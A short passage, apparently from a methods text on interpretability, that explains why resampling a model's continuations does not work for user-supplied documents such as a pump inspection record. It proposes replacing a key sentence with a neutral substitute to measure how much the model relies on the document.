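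Resampling doesn't transfer directly to a document that a user supplies. If the investigator cut the pump record before (2) and let a model continue, the model would invent the rest, perhaps with no inspection and no crack. The question about the crack would then have no answer. Because the model didn't write the original record, its continuations show what it expects such records to contain, not how it used this one.

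The investigator can still resample the model's response to a document. They could replace (2) with a neutral substitute, have the model reason from the beginning many times with each version of the record, and compare the answers. Each chain would then be a natural response to the record the model was given. But the result would depend on how well the substitute preserved the links to the other sentences, and it would measure reliance on the document rather than on any step of the reasoning.
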